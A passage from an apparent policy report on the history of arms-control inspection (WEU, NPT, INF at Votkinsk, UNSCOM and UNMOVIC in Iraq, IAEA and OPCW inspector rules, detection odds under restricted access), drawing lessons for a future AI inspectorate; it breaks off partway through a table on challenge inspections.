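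France's first nuclear bombers entered service in 1964. Four years later, the agency still did no control work on atomic weapons (Hansard, 1968). A ministerial answer in Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control* had earlier confirmed that it employed no experts on them. The French government regarded its deterrent as a matter of national sovereignty. It also had a legal defence, which CVCE's *Armaments control* summarises from a French note of 1961: the WEU had never exercised its powers over nuclear stocks, so nobody could accuse it of failing to do its job. The drafters had made the controls depend on an announcement by the government they would restrict, and the other members did not press France on the matter.

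West Germany was the most restricted member and caused the least trouble. France had feared that it would form more than twelve divisions, but it did not reach twelve until the end of 1963. Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, and attributes most of the conflicts within the agency to Franco-British rivalry. The one serious gap in the controls on West Germany was geographical, as in the 1920s, because the ban covered only manufacture on German soil. In 1957 France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to cooperate on military technology, including nuclear work in France, and the WEU learned of the agreement afterwards.

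West Germany could also get its limits changed if it requested a change, NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended it, and two-thirds of the Council approved. Members changed the list eleven times, lifted the last naval limits in 1980 and removed the other conventional ones in 1984. Germans came to resent the limits only in the 1970s, when shipyards short of work lost export orders to neighbouring countries that could build larger warships. Gerhold suspects that the allies had come to use the limits to protect a technological lead. In 1968, for example, they banned nuclear propulsion for German warships just as West Germany was completing a nuclear-powered merchant ship.

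### Two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI also commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament but, like the Versailles preamble, sets no deadline.

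The treaty does not require the five to accept any safeguards, but each has volunteered some of its civilian plants for inspection. Each government lists plants, the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect, and the government can later remove a plant from the list. These inspections cannot show whether the country is making bombs, which the treaty allows it to do. Their original purpose was largely commercial. West German and Japanese companies worried that inspectors would burden them and learn their secrets while their American competitors were not inspected, so in December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection too.

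Compulsory safeguards account for most of the IAEA's workload. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the total at about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The commission in Germany carried out more checks than that every four months, but the IAEA also has cameras and seals that keep working between visits.

In 1997, the IAEA's board responded to Iraq's secret programme by approving a model Additional Protocol that widened these safeguards. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium.

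Each state decides whether to adopt the protocol. Most NPT members have, but Brazil and Egypt have long refused. Brazil has argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not take on new duties while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Those five adopted their own versions with broad exceptions, and the American version lets the government exclude anything of direct national security significance. Iraq's cheating therefore led to heavier inspections mainly for other countries that had renounced nuclear weapons.

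### Does exemption make a regime unstable?

India refused to sign the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Critics of unequal regimes have since developed that objection into a general prediction, which depends on four premises:

1. Exempt members keep a capability that gives them security and standing.
2. Inspected members carry costs that the exempt ones avoid, and they resent it.
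3. States that resent the burden, or want the standing, will cheat, leave or refuse to join.
4. A regime that loses enough of these states stops working.

India's history supports the first premise and part of the third. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear-armed state after further tests in 1998. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded to the first test by forming a suppliers' group, and India spent about three decades largely cut off from nuclear trade. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which agreed to place its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its military ones outside. This gave India something close to the exemption it had objected to.

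India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it was also worried about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. More equal inspections would not have made India safer unless they had also disarmed China. Pakistan and Israel, the other two nuclear-armed states that never joined, stayed out mainly because of concerns about their neighbours.

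The treaty's membership is the main evidence against the third premise. About 190 states have joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. South Africa dismantled its bombs and signed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Argentina and Brazil, which had called the treaty discriminatory for years, joined in the 1990s. Most governments have never wanted a bomb, so they give up little by renouncing one, and they gain more from their neighbours' restraint than they would from equality with the United States.

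Membership is an imperfect measure of stability, though. Iraq cheated as a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Members can also show resentment without leaving. Brazil stayed in the NPT but refused the Additional Protocol. Many other members signed the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) counts 95 signatories, 21 of which have yet to ratify.

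The same team tested whether demanding inspections discourage states from ratifying agreements they have signed. Across the arms control agreements in the Uppsala database, those with more verification mechanisms had a slightly smaller gap between signatures and ratifications, but the relationship was not statistically significant. This is mild evidence against the idea that the burden of inspection drives states away. The test leaves out states like India that never signed, and counting mechanisms does not distinguish treaties that inspect everyone from those that exempt a few.

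Exempt parties can end a regime too. Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest verification in their ranking, including that of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to political symmetry between the parties. But that deal subjected only Iran to inspection, and the United States left it in 2018 while Iran was still keeping to its main limits. The argument from resentment doesn't account for this because it concerns only the inspected parties.

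Germany is the closest case to a controlled comparison, since it was the most restricted party in two regimes. In the 1920s it evaded the rules as soon as it could. After 1954 it complied, although Britain and France enjoyed exemptions that it did not. This time it had negotiated the terms, sat on the Council and had a procedure for loosening its limits. It had also received sovereignty and NATO protection in exchange. The comparison is not conclusive, because the Soviet threat and the presence of Allied troops might have kept West Germany loyal even on worse terms. But it suggests that exemption is a weaker cause of collapse than the general argument claims, and that a restricted party will tolerate a lot of unequal treatment if it gets something valuable in return. Tanner reaches a related judgment on Versailles, attributing its failure less to Germany's imposed disarmament than to the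 League's inability to follow it with disarmament for everyone else.

Companies may find it easier to leave than states do. *Signed but Not Sealed* points out that an AI company can move to a country with laxer rules, while an army cannot. It also mentions that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay its AI Act. Neither example shows a company moving abroad to avoid inspection. Still, the NPT's wide membership is poor evidence that AI developers would accept rules that exempted their rivals.

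### The study of 128 agreements

In Mangipudi's 2026 study of 128 arms control agreements, the authority to inspect (access) rose with the burden of compliance, while the ability to contest a finding (recourse) lagged behind. States settled for declarations and consultation far more often than inspection. Inspection and heavy obligations were concentrated in two-party agreements, whereas agreements with many members offered more consultation and weaker inspection powers. The team concluded that verification has historically concentrated power, and warned that an international AI inspectorate could give most states a seat and a complaints procedure but no real authority.

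The work came out of a hackathon. According to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an account by one of the organisers, teams had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages. That leaves little time for a second person to code the agreements independently and compare the results, a check that matters because how heavy a burden is can be hard to judge consistently. The underlying database is more substantial, although the Alva Myrdal Centre still lists the paper introducing it as forthcoming.

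Its central finding is also weaker than it sounds. A clause that lets one party inspect a missile base obliges another party to open that base, so access and burden should rise together almost by definition. Recourse need not rise with them, because one good dispute clause can cover many inspections. The inspection mechanisms that Chennery and colleagues analysed from the same database came from only 31 agreements, so much of the correlation may simply reflect the difference between treaties with inspections and treaties without them.

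A joint rise in access and burden also does not show that power has become concentrated. Under the INF Treaty, both were high but applied equally to Washington and Moscow. The team recognised that its coding could not capture who inspects whom, and added two questions that the data could not answer: whether a regime rests on consent or coercion, and whether a state can leave without ruinous consequences. These questions are sensible, but the answers depend on the reader's judgment of each case.

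The two German regimes are better evidence for the claim about recourse than the correlation is. In the 1920s the German government tried to bypass the commission and take its complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, but the Allies forbade this in 1922. In 1957 the WEU's members signed a convention that would have given the agency clear rights of entry to private factories and set up a tribunal for disputes over inspections. France never ratified it, so it never came into force. The agency still inspected factories, with West Germany's cooperation and under a 1961 German law, but the tribunal never opened.

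## Who employs the inspectors: treaty parties, lent staff and international officials

A government that cannot appeal against an inspector's finding has good reason to care who the inspector works for. It can ask who selects, pays and can remove the inspectors, and who debriefs them on what they saw. The answers were very different for the party inspectors of the INF Treaty, the staff whom governments lent to the United Nations in Iraq, and the international officials of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

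| | Party inspectors (INF Treaty) | Lent staff (Iraq, 1991–1998) | International officials (IAEA, OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Their own government, but the host can reject names | Governments offer them, and the UN commission chooses | The organisation, but the host can reject names |
| Who pays them | Their own government | Usually their own government | The organisation |
| Who can remove them | Their own government, or the host for misconduct | The commission or their own government | The organisation |
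| Who debriefs them | Their own government | The commission, and often their own government afterwards | The organisation |

### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, a missile that closely resembled the SS-20, which it had promised to destroy. The SS-20 carried three warheads and was 16.49 metres long. In its launch canister it weighed 42.7 tonnes, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The Votkinsk plant had assembled SS-20s and was now assembling SS-25s, which had a longer range and which the treaty allowed. The missiles' first stages looked alike from outside, and both missiles left the plant in closed canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, so an inspector could tell them apart by measuring the second stage.

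American inspectors could not enter the plant, as *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes, and the treaty's inspection protocol prescribed what happened at the gate:

1. The Soviet side kept a perimeter around the plant with one main gate, where a road and a rail line ran no more than 50 metres apart. Anything that could hold an SS-20, or its 8.58-metre first stage, had to leave that way. The plant could have two other exits, which the Americans fitted with sensors, and inspectors could patrol the fence.
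2. Before a large, heavy shipment reached the gate, the Soviet side declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big and heavy as the banned ones.
3. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold an SS-20 or its first stage, it drove on.
4. If the vehicle was big enough but the Soviet side had declared no such missile, the inspectors could look inside. If they saw a container or covered object of sufficient size, the Soviet side had to prove that it was harmless.
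5. If the Soviet side had declared a missile, the inspectors measured the canister from outside and could take an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages, with the missile still inside.
6. Soviet escorts observed the measurements and certified them. After each month the American team leader wrote a factual report, to which the Soviet side could add comments. Both sides signed it and kept a copy.

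These inspectors did not claim to be neutral. They had to be citizens of the country that sent them, and the protocol forbade them to disclose what they learned without that country's permission. The American inspectors' job included a debriefing in Washington. George Connell, one of the first two American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter he was "paid to be skeptical". Most of his team were not government employees. To save on staff, the United States hired up to 23 of the 30 inspectors, including technicians, linguists and cooks, through the Hughes Technical Services Company. Officers from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States had set up for the treaty, supervised them.

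The host had some control over the inspectors. Each side submitted a list of no more than 200 people for gate duty, and the other side had 20 days to reject any of them. The host could later have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. The Americans at Votkinsk had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave their compound of about 2.5 acres, and escorts went with them.

### Why each side put up with the other's inspectors

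Each government needed to convince only itself, and it trusted the team it had chosen. The procedure also left little room for bias. An inspector's opinion of the Soviet Union would not change the measured length of a missile stage, and a Soviet escort had to sign for the measurement.

Each side could also retaliate, so harassing inspectors at one site would have invited harassment at the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their own inspectors at Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there between tours to check on it themselves.

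The Soviet inspectors had much less to find. The plant at Magna had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, but had stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. The treaty let the Soviets monitor this former production plant because the United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the site each week. The inspectors had the right to install an imaging system but chose not to. They used a tape measure and a rod to check whether large cargo exceeded the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across.

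Moscow accepted this uneven exchange as part of a larger bargain. In the first 60 days of inspections, which checked both sides' initial declarations, American teams carried out 114 and Soviet teams 31, because the Soviet Union had many more sites. The Soviet Union also destroyed more than twice as many missiles, 1,846 against 846. In return, the United States gave up its missiles in western Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union's own officers could confirm that they were gone.

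Reciprocity did not prevent disputes. The United States considered CargoScan, its X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, essential, but in February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the storage of its data, the operating procedures and the radiation safety rules. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar that had come out of the plant carrying a missile. The Americans watched the car until 9 March, when their commander had the canister opened and looked inside before plant officials took the car away. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical changes, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

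The inspectors knew at once that the Soviet side had denied them a right, and they worked for a government powerful enough to do something about it. An official of an international organisation would have had to report the refusal and wait for the members to agree on a response.

The countries that hosted the missiles admitted foreign inspectors without gaining a right to send their own. West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had American missiles or bases for them, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia had Soviet ones. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that only the two superpowers were parties to the treaty, although inspections on other countries' territory needed those countries' consent.

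### The end of reciprocal inspection

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, it had no inspectors to send and had to rely on its own intelligence. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed that August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

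Reciprocal inspection of long-range missiles lasted longer. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Unlike START I, it did not allow a permanent team at a factory gate. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections in total when the pandemic halted the programme in March 2020.

The visits never restarted. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, the United States tried to resume them in the second half of 2022 and Russia refused. Russia argued that Western sanctions and airspace closures made it hard for its inspectors to reach the United States, while Americans could still travel to Russia. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russian participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States stopped supplying some of its data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Retaliation had helped keep inspections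 going at Votkinsk and Magna in 1990, when both governments wanted the treaty to survive, but in 2023 it only completed the shutdown.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump had not taken up a Russian offer to respect the treaty's central limits for another year, and that his administration wanted talks that included China. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), also from the association, says that the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and were not actively negotiating new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) gave a slightly more hopeful assessment, because the two governments had reportedly agreed to keep talking about a successor.

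There were also reports that both sides might keep observing the old limits informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* noted that neither president had agreed to this and that the reports did not mention verification. The arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov thought such an arrangement would be largely symbolic without inspections, though it might add a very small amount of predictability, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* By then, neither country's inspectors had counted the other's missiles on site for almost six years.

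### Borrowed experts in Iraq

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 stopped fighting before it destroyed Iraq's weapons programmes, and did not occupy the country. Tanner describes arms control after such a war as a substitute for continuing it. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help.

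UNSCOM had greater powers than almost any other inspectorate. Its teams could go anywhere without notice, take samples, copy documents, question officials and fly their own aircraft over Iraq. Iraq could not reject individual inspectors. When it expelled the American ones in November 1997, the Security Council condemned the decision, and UNSCOM pulled out nearly everyone else until Iraq let the Americans back a week later.

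UNSCOM had almost no staff of its own, so governments lent it weapons designers, chemists, missile engineers and intelligence analysts. Many stayed on their home governments' payrolls, and Iraq cited this when it called them spies, according to a *Boston Globe* article quoted by FAIR (2002), an American media watchdog. Few countries had people who knew how to build such weapons, and even fewer could supply intelligence on where Iraq had hidden them. UNSCOM relied most on the United States and Britain, joined by Israel from the mid-1990s.

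The inspectors used this borrowed knowledge to find evidence of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991, acting on American intelligence, they photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. That September a team found documents in Baghdad on nuclear weapons design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days because it refused to give them back. UNSCOM later supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent.

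UNSCOM's biologists exposed a programme that Iraq had denied having. They established that Iraq had imported around 40 tonnes of growth medium, used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 to making biological agents, but it admitted to putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. UNSCOM demolished the main production plant the following year.

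### Diplomats at the presidential sites

In late 1997 Iraq declared eight "presidential sites", containing more than 1,000 buildings, closed to UNSCOM. In January 1998 it also obstructed a team led by Scott Ritter, an American whom it accused of working for the CIA. Ritter had earlier served as a Marine officer on the first American inspection team at Votkinsk. He could legitimately report to Washington in that role, but as an UNSCOM inspector he was supposed to work for the United Nations.

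After the United States threatened air strikes, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement on 23 February 1998. Iraq promised unrestricted access everywhere, but at the eight sites a special group would carry out the inspections. Senior diplomats appointed by Annan would accompany the experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA, watch how they behaved and report any concerns. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, led the group.

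The diplomats gave Iraq witnesses who did not work for an intelligence service, which made it easier for Iraq to back down, but they could not make the inspections more productive. The group visited all eight sites in late March and early April, more than a month after the agreement, and found no banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, reported that the buildings had clearly been emptied beforehand. The inspectors saw no documents or computers at the sites outside Baghdad. The arrangement was an early attempt at managed access that addressed Iraq's distrust of the inspectors but did not reduce its ability to hide evidence.

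Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back.

### The spying disclosures of 1999

In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, quoted American officials who admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work. UNSCOM's leaders had known about the operation, named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to intercept radio messages from Iraqis who were hiding weapons.

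A more damaging report followed in March, when Gellman (1999) described in the *Washington Post* a second operation that UNSCOM had not approved. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when the commission began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside that picked up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The intercepted traffic was useful for planning air strikes but had very little to do with banned weapons.

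Washington told neither Rolf Ekéus, the Swede who then headed UNSCOM, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler. It did tell Duelfer, to make sure headquarters staff did not get in the way. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel named James Moore, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge, who would explain little of what he was doing. Washington, which had lent the engineer, eventually recalled Moore, one of the people supposed to supervise him.

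Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekéus doubted the account because, he said, Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and would have noticed anything out of place. But the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. One official explained the secrecy by saying that the United States wanted its own access to Iraqi military communications in case the UN operation ended.

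The disclosures also exposed a problem with more ordinary debriefing. A senior American official had told reporters in January that lent staff worked only for UNSCOM while they were in Iraq, but that the government debriefed them afterwards. In 1991 Ekéus had ended the practice of American team leaders reporting directly to Washington during an inspection. But he could not control what lent staff said after they went home, or offer them careers that would make them depend on the UN.

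Butler reportedly told associates that if the reports were true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". State Department spokesman James Rubin argued that UNSCOM set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. If anything, that distinction makes the damage look worse, because a state that can choose whether to join a regime may refuse if it expects spies, whereas Iraq had to admit inspectors under threat of force.

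### UNMOVIC: the same task with UN employees

A UN panel reviewed the disarmament of Iraq in early 1999. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and that it largely defended UNSCOM's record. But it also recommended replacing experts on loan with UN employees wherever possible. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

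UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees whose salaries came out of Iraqi oil revenue, according to its *Basic facts*. The UN controlled the account, so Iraq could not stop their wages. The chairman, Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA, was willing to hire former UNSCOM inspectors for their experience. The Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* reports that they had to compete for the posts and give the UN their complete allegiance.

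Governments kept some influence through a College of Commissioners, which had 16 appointed members and Blix as chair. It met at least four times a year to discuss his reports before they went to the Security Council. One member, John Wolf, was an American assistant secretary of state. He could argue with Blix about a draft but had no authority over the inspectors who had gathered the facts.

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited. It found some undeclared empty chemical warheads and judged that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range. Iraq had destroyed 72 of these missiles under supervision by the time the inspectors left. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.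 Both said they needed more time to answer the remaining questions.

The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March 2003 because, they said, Iraq was hiding such weapons. An American-led search team found no stockpiles after the invasion and concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them in 1991. Duelfer, by then working for the CIA, wrote the team's final report.

Blix asked governments for intelligence and made clear that UNMOVIC would give none in return. He later said inspectors had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies had suggested, and that none of the three held banned weapons. UN employees could check the agencies' claims and report that the claims were wrong without worrying about their next posting at home.

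This does not prove that UN employees would have done better in 1991. UNMOVIC had UNSCOM's archive and very little left to find, and a large army on Iraq's border encouraged Iraq to cooperate. UNSCOM faced a government still concealing an entire biological weapons programme. It might never have exposed that programme without specialists and intelligence from national weapons laboratories and spy agencies.

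### The right to reject an inspector

The IAEA and the OPCW recruit their own inspectors, who promise to take no instructions from any government. But states can keep particular inspectors out. Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA sends a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector. The state can refuse, or accept and change its mind later, without giving a reason. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can similarly reject inspectors on the OPCW's list.

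States want the right to exclude individual inspectors partly because of cases like UNSCOM's. A government that suspects one inspector of spying can exclude that person and still admit the rest, and many governments would probably not have accepted inspections without this right.

Iran has shown how a state can weaken inspections by using its right to reject inspectors. It barred 38 inspectors in 2007 after the Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. They included experts in uranium enrichment, the part of Iran's programme that worried other governments most. Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the decision but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran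 said it was responding to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany on the agency's board. In November 2024 Iran agreed only to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors.

The superpowers had the same right in 1988, but a government that rejected too many names could expect the other to do the same. The IAEA has no facilities of its own for Iranians to inspect, so it could only protest and ask its members for support. A safer rule would let a state object freely when the agency first proposes an inspector, but require evidence of misconduct for any later objection. Before UNMOVIC's inspections began, the Security Council went further in Resolution 1441 and left the choice of inspectors entirely to UNMOVIC and the IAEA. The Council could impose that on Iraq, but the IAEA would have to persuade each state to amend its agreement.

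### Pay, tenure and dismissal

The OPCW also loses expertise because its members decided that it should not offer lifetime careers and generally limit staff to seven years' service. The limit brings in people with recent experience, shares out posts among nationalities and makes it harder for inspectors to become entrenched. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it also causes a brain drain. An inspector who must leave after seven years will start looking for another job well before then, possibly with a government or company that the OPCW inspects.

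Members can also put pressure on the head of an organisation. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the Brazilian who was the OPCW's first director general, of mismanagement, and called a special conference to remove him. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have meant OPCW inspections there. The United States was the OPCW's largest contributor, so other members had to consider the organisation's budget as well as the merits of the case. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then he had a successor.

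### What officials still have to borrow

International officials also depend on governments for information. In 1993 the IAEA suspected that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste, and its board saw evidence of two undeclared sites in American satellite photographs. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there a few months later and found particles of processed uranium that Iran could not credibly explain.

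Iran could have dismissed Israel's claim as propaganda, but it was harder to dismiss samples that IAEA employees had collected and the agency's network of laboratories had analysed. The agency had used a tip from a partisan government without borrowing that government's staff, much as Blix tried to do in Iraq. Governments still have some influence, because they can supply tips about their enemies and keep quiet about their friends. Commercial satellite images have only partly solved that problem.

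Skill is harder to obtain in this way, because it comes with the person. An inspectorate can limit the risk by paying lent experts itself, fixing their terms so that their governments cannot recall them, and keeping them away from communications equipment. It can also forbid their governments to debrief them, but it cannot reliably enforce this. Judging by the record in Iraq, lent staff are worth the risk when the inspected state is hiding a programme that few outsiders understand. They are a poor choice for permanent monitoring, which needs the host's continuing consent, because one spying scandal can end that consent.

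An AI inspectorate would find it hard to do without lent staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors. Unless governments agreed to pay far above normal UN salaries, an AI inspectorate would have to borrow engineers from intelligence agencies or rival AI companies. The agencies might want to learn how the models work, and the companies certainly would. Nonprofit evaluators are another possible source. METR, which tests AI models, has already had staff working inside the developer Anthropic.

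## Restricted access and what inspectors can still detect

Inspectors rarely see everything they ask for, whoever employs them. Most hosts have military or commercial secrets unrelated to the commitment, a few have a breach to hide, and both kinds will want to restrict access. How much this limits what inspectors can establish depends on what the host restricts and whether they can establish the same facts another way.

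### Six kinds of limit

| Limit on | Example | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Inspectors may visit only declared sites | A secret plant somewhere else |
| Time | Days pass between the request and entry | Anything the host can move or clean up |
| Records | Purchase ledgers or research files stay closed | Production too large for its stated purpose |
| People | The host chooses who answers questions | Plans, orders and past work that left few traces |
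| Instruments | Inspectors may not use their own detectors or take samples away | A substance they cannot recognise by eye |
| Publication | The host can have material removed from the report | A breach that inspectors found but other members never hear about |

Limits on where inspectors can go are usually the most serious, because even excellent inspectors can't find violations at sites they don't visit. The OPCW suspected for years that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the new authorities added undeclared facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration in June 2026, eighteen months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

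Information from people can compensate for limits on where inspectors can go. OPCW (2026) describes one undeclared location that Assad's former chemical weapons experts disclosed in August 2025. The inspectors postponed their visit until Syria could provide for their safety. Meanwhile, they advised the authorities not to move the items there, since some might count as chemical weapons.

Delay matters more for some breaches than for others. A government can remove documents in an hour, but it cannot move a reactor, and chemical agents can leave traces in soil and drains. Remote monitoring helps cover the time between visits. In the Uppsala data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates used it at eight to nine times the rate of party inspectors.

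Inspectors often have wide access in one respect and narrow access in another. Chennery and colleagues found that international inspectors tend to have access to broader areas, while party inspectors examine particular items in more depth. American inspectors at Votkinsk, for example, could measure a missile stage but could not enter the factory.

Inspectors can still detect a breach when they can't publish everything they find, but the restriction can prevent anyone else from acting on it. The same problem arises when AI companies redact outside evaluators' reports.

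### What random visits can find

Suppose a country has N sites, v of them violate an agreement, and inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one violating site is

1 − C(N−v, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible set of visits, and the numerator counts the sets that include only innocent sites.

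If two of 20 sites have violations, inspectors can choose five sites in 15,504 ways, of which 8,568 miss both violations. Inspectors who visit five sites at random therefore have about a 45% chance of finding at least one violation. Visiting ten sites raises the chance to about 76%.

Now let the government close four of the 20 sites. The chance of success then depends on where the violations are:

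| Visits | All 20 sites open | Four closed, both violations in open sites | Four closed, one violation in each group | Four closed, both violations in closed sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 54% | 31% | 0% |
| 10 | 76% | 88% | 63% | 0% |
| 16 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If both violations are in the closed sites, no number of visits to the other 16 will find them. If the violations were spread at random, both would fall in the closed group only about 3% of the time. But a government that chooses which sites to close, or can move its illegal work into them, can arrange for both to be there.

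Opening closed sites can therefore matter more than making many visits. Suppose inspectors think there is a 60% chance that both violations are in the closed sites. Visiting all 16 open sites then gives them a 40% chance of finding a violation, which is lower than their chance with five random visits and every site open. If the chance that both violations are in the closed sites is above about 55%, negotiators should be willing to give up eleven of the sixteen visits to open the last four sites.

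The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they visit the site. Limits on records, people and instruments make this less likely. If inspectors have only an even chance of recognising a violation, visiting ten of 20 open sites gives them about a 44% chance of detecting one, roughly the same as visiting five sites and recognising every violation there.

Real inspection rates are often much lower than in this example. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 British organisations that declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals. The OPCW carried out three inspections in this category in Britain in 2025. If each organisation had one site and two were cheating, three random visits would have a 9% chance of reaching at least one of the two. With three visits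 every year for ten years, the chance would rise to about 61%, provided that the cheating continued at the same two sites.

Finding one violation is also much easier than finding them all. One is enough to expose a cheating government, but disarming a country requires finding everything. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that more than 100 locations in Syria might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, and that its teams had visited 20 since the previous March. If exactly two of 100 locations held weapons, 20 random visits would have a 36% chance of finding at least one and a 4% chance of finding both. The OPCW's odds in Syria are probably better, because former officials guide its teams.

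### The clock of a challenge inspection

The OPCW's routine inspectors visit declared sites. A member that suspects another of cheating elsewhere can demand a challenge inspection of any location on the other's territory. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, grants this right, and an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

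| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | The requesting state sends its concern and supporting information to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council |
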